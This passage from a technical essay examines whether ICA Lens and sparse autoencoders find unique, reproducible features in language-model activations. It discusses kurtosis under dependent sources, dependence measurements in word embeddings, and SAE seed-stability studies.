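Dependence between features that occur in the same documents is probably more damaging. For example, two features might appear only in the same fifth of the documents. Within those documents, each is active on half of the tokens, independently of the other, with a value of $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ at random. Each feature has variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 7. Their sum and difference, rescaled to variance 1, have an excess kurtosis of 9.5, so a search for high kurtosis returns the sum and difference instead of the features.

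In general, let two uncorrelated sources have the same positive excess kurtosis $k_4$, and let $c = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2s_2^2] - 1$ measure their dependence. If their other mixed fourth moments are zero, kurtosis is highest along the true directions as long as $c$ is below $k_4/3$. The example fails this condition because $c$ is 4 and $k_4/3$ is only 2.3.

Nobody can measure $c$ for the true features of a language model, but Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured it between ICA components of word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They used embeddings with 300 dimensions. Independent components would give an average product of squares of 1. For pairs with related meanings, they found much higher values:

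| First component | Second component | Average product of squares |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, proteins | acid, hydrogen | 2.32 |
| Greek, Athens | goddess, gods | 2.00 |
| dishes, sauce | beer, brewing | 1.93 |
| dishes, sauce | statesman, astronomer | 0.99 |

Words such as "ribose" contribute most to the first value because they belong to both components. Oyama and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to judge which of two components was closer in meaning to a given one. It chose the component most dependent on the given one 69% of the time and a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. The remaining dependence is therefore related to meaning and is unlikely to be only sampling error.

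If two features of a language model were as dependent as the first pair, $c$ would be 1.32, and kurtosis would favour the true directions only if $k_4$ were above about 4. A word component with a kurtosis of 100 is well above that threshold. The Gemma components for accusations of bad behaviour and immigration policy have little margin, with kurtoses of 4.3 and 6.3. The calculation is only a rough guide, since embeddings are not activations and ICA Lens uses tanh instead of kurtosis.

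The model may also have more features than dimensions. ICA Lens returns at most $d$ components, and in the earlier example with 7,680 sources, such a fit missed at least nine tenths of them and returned the rest at an angle to their true directions. *Future projects* suggests getting around this limit by fitting ICA to different collections of text, which may reveal different directions. Under Comon's theorem, the mixing matrix fixes the directions, so they should not change with the text as long as the sources stay independent. If they do change, several fits together may find more directions, but no single fit is the model's unique decomposition.

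### Do different runs find the same features?

The most direct evidence on uniqueness comes from SAEs, because researchers have trained many of them on the same data. In an early test, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared training runs from two random seeds and found them robust to the choice of seed.

Paulo and Belrose reached a different conclusion in 2025 after training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each were still not shared with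 any of the others.

Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Features without a match often had good descriptions, so being easy to interpret did not make a feature reproducible. The standard for a match was also loose, because a cosine of 0.7 allows matched features to be about 46 degrees apart.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur across runs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

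The proportion of unstable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. An older design that penalises the total size of the feature values left less than 1% of features unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier positive results used this design and fewer features, which may help explain why the early report's results looked so much better.

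Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together span nearly the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Nearly Gaussian sources in ICA behave similarly.

Liu and Han do not report fitting ICA Lens to separate halves of the data or to Gaussian noise, so no comparable figures exist for it. They compare ICA with public SAEs, and most components have a moderate cosine with their nearest SAE feature. In the audited GPT-2 sample, the lowest cosine was 0.10, the median example 0.44 and the highest 0.75. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and 30,000 other random directions would be about 0.15, so the median example agrees far better than chance. But a cosine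 of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, so the comparison does not confirm the exact directions found by either method.

The evidence is more favourable for word embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found ICA axes with consistent meanings across languages and embedding algorithms, and even between words and images. This agreement is hard to explain as an accident of one data set, and it supports the existence of shared semantic axes. But estimated axes can have the same meaning even if their directions are off by more than a few degrees.

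### Using the directions without uniqueness

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. The same view of ICA is well supported, because a test can show that a direction is useful whether or not it is unique.

Liu and Han ran two such tests. In the first, a simple classifier predicted the topic or another property of a text from a handful of components. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA. The comparison with PCA is more informative because, when ICA keeps all the dimensions, the two methods describe the same space and differ only in scale and rotation. ICA's rotation must therefore concentrate useful information in fewer components.

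In the second test, Liu and Han set the components most associated with one class to zero and checked whether this reduced the performance of that class's classifier more than the others'. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

This may be enough for exploring a model. A component can suggest a hypothesis, which a researcher then tests with new text or by changing the activation. If the component is misleading, the researcher loses little, since fitting ICA takes little compute.

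Several common uses of ICA on language-model activations implicitly assume that the decomposition is unique. One is concluding that a model does not represent a concept. Even if no component in a fit responds to deception, the model may still represent deception along a direction that the fit missed or spread over many components. Counting features and tracking a component from one version of a model to the next also depend on uniqueness.

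Another is reading a component as one concept. If the estimated direction for "after" were 30 degrees from the true one in whitened coordinates, the word's score would fall from about 22.6 to 19.6. That would probably still be the highest score at that token, so the label would pass the expert's test. But a quarter of the component's variance would come from other features. Setting the component to zero would leave a quarter of the signal for "after" in place and disturb the other features.

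Labels are weak evidence that SAE features reflect what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The features could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, and the problem became apparent only when few of them reappeared in training from another seed.

ICA Lens lacks the split-half check, which would take little work because Liu and Han have released their code. Anyone could run it for GPT-2 Small on two separate sets of documents and report the agreement for words and for topics individually.
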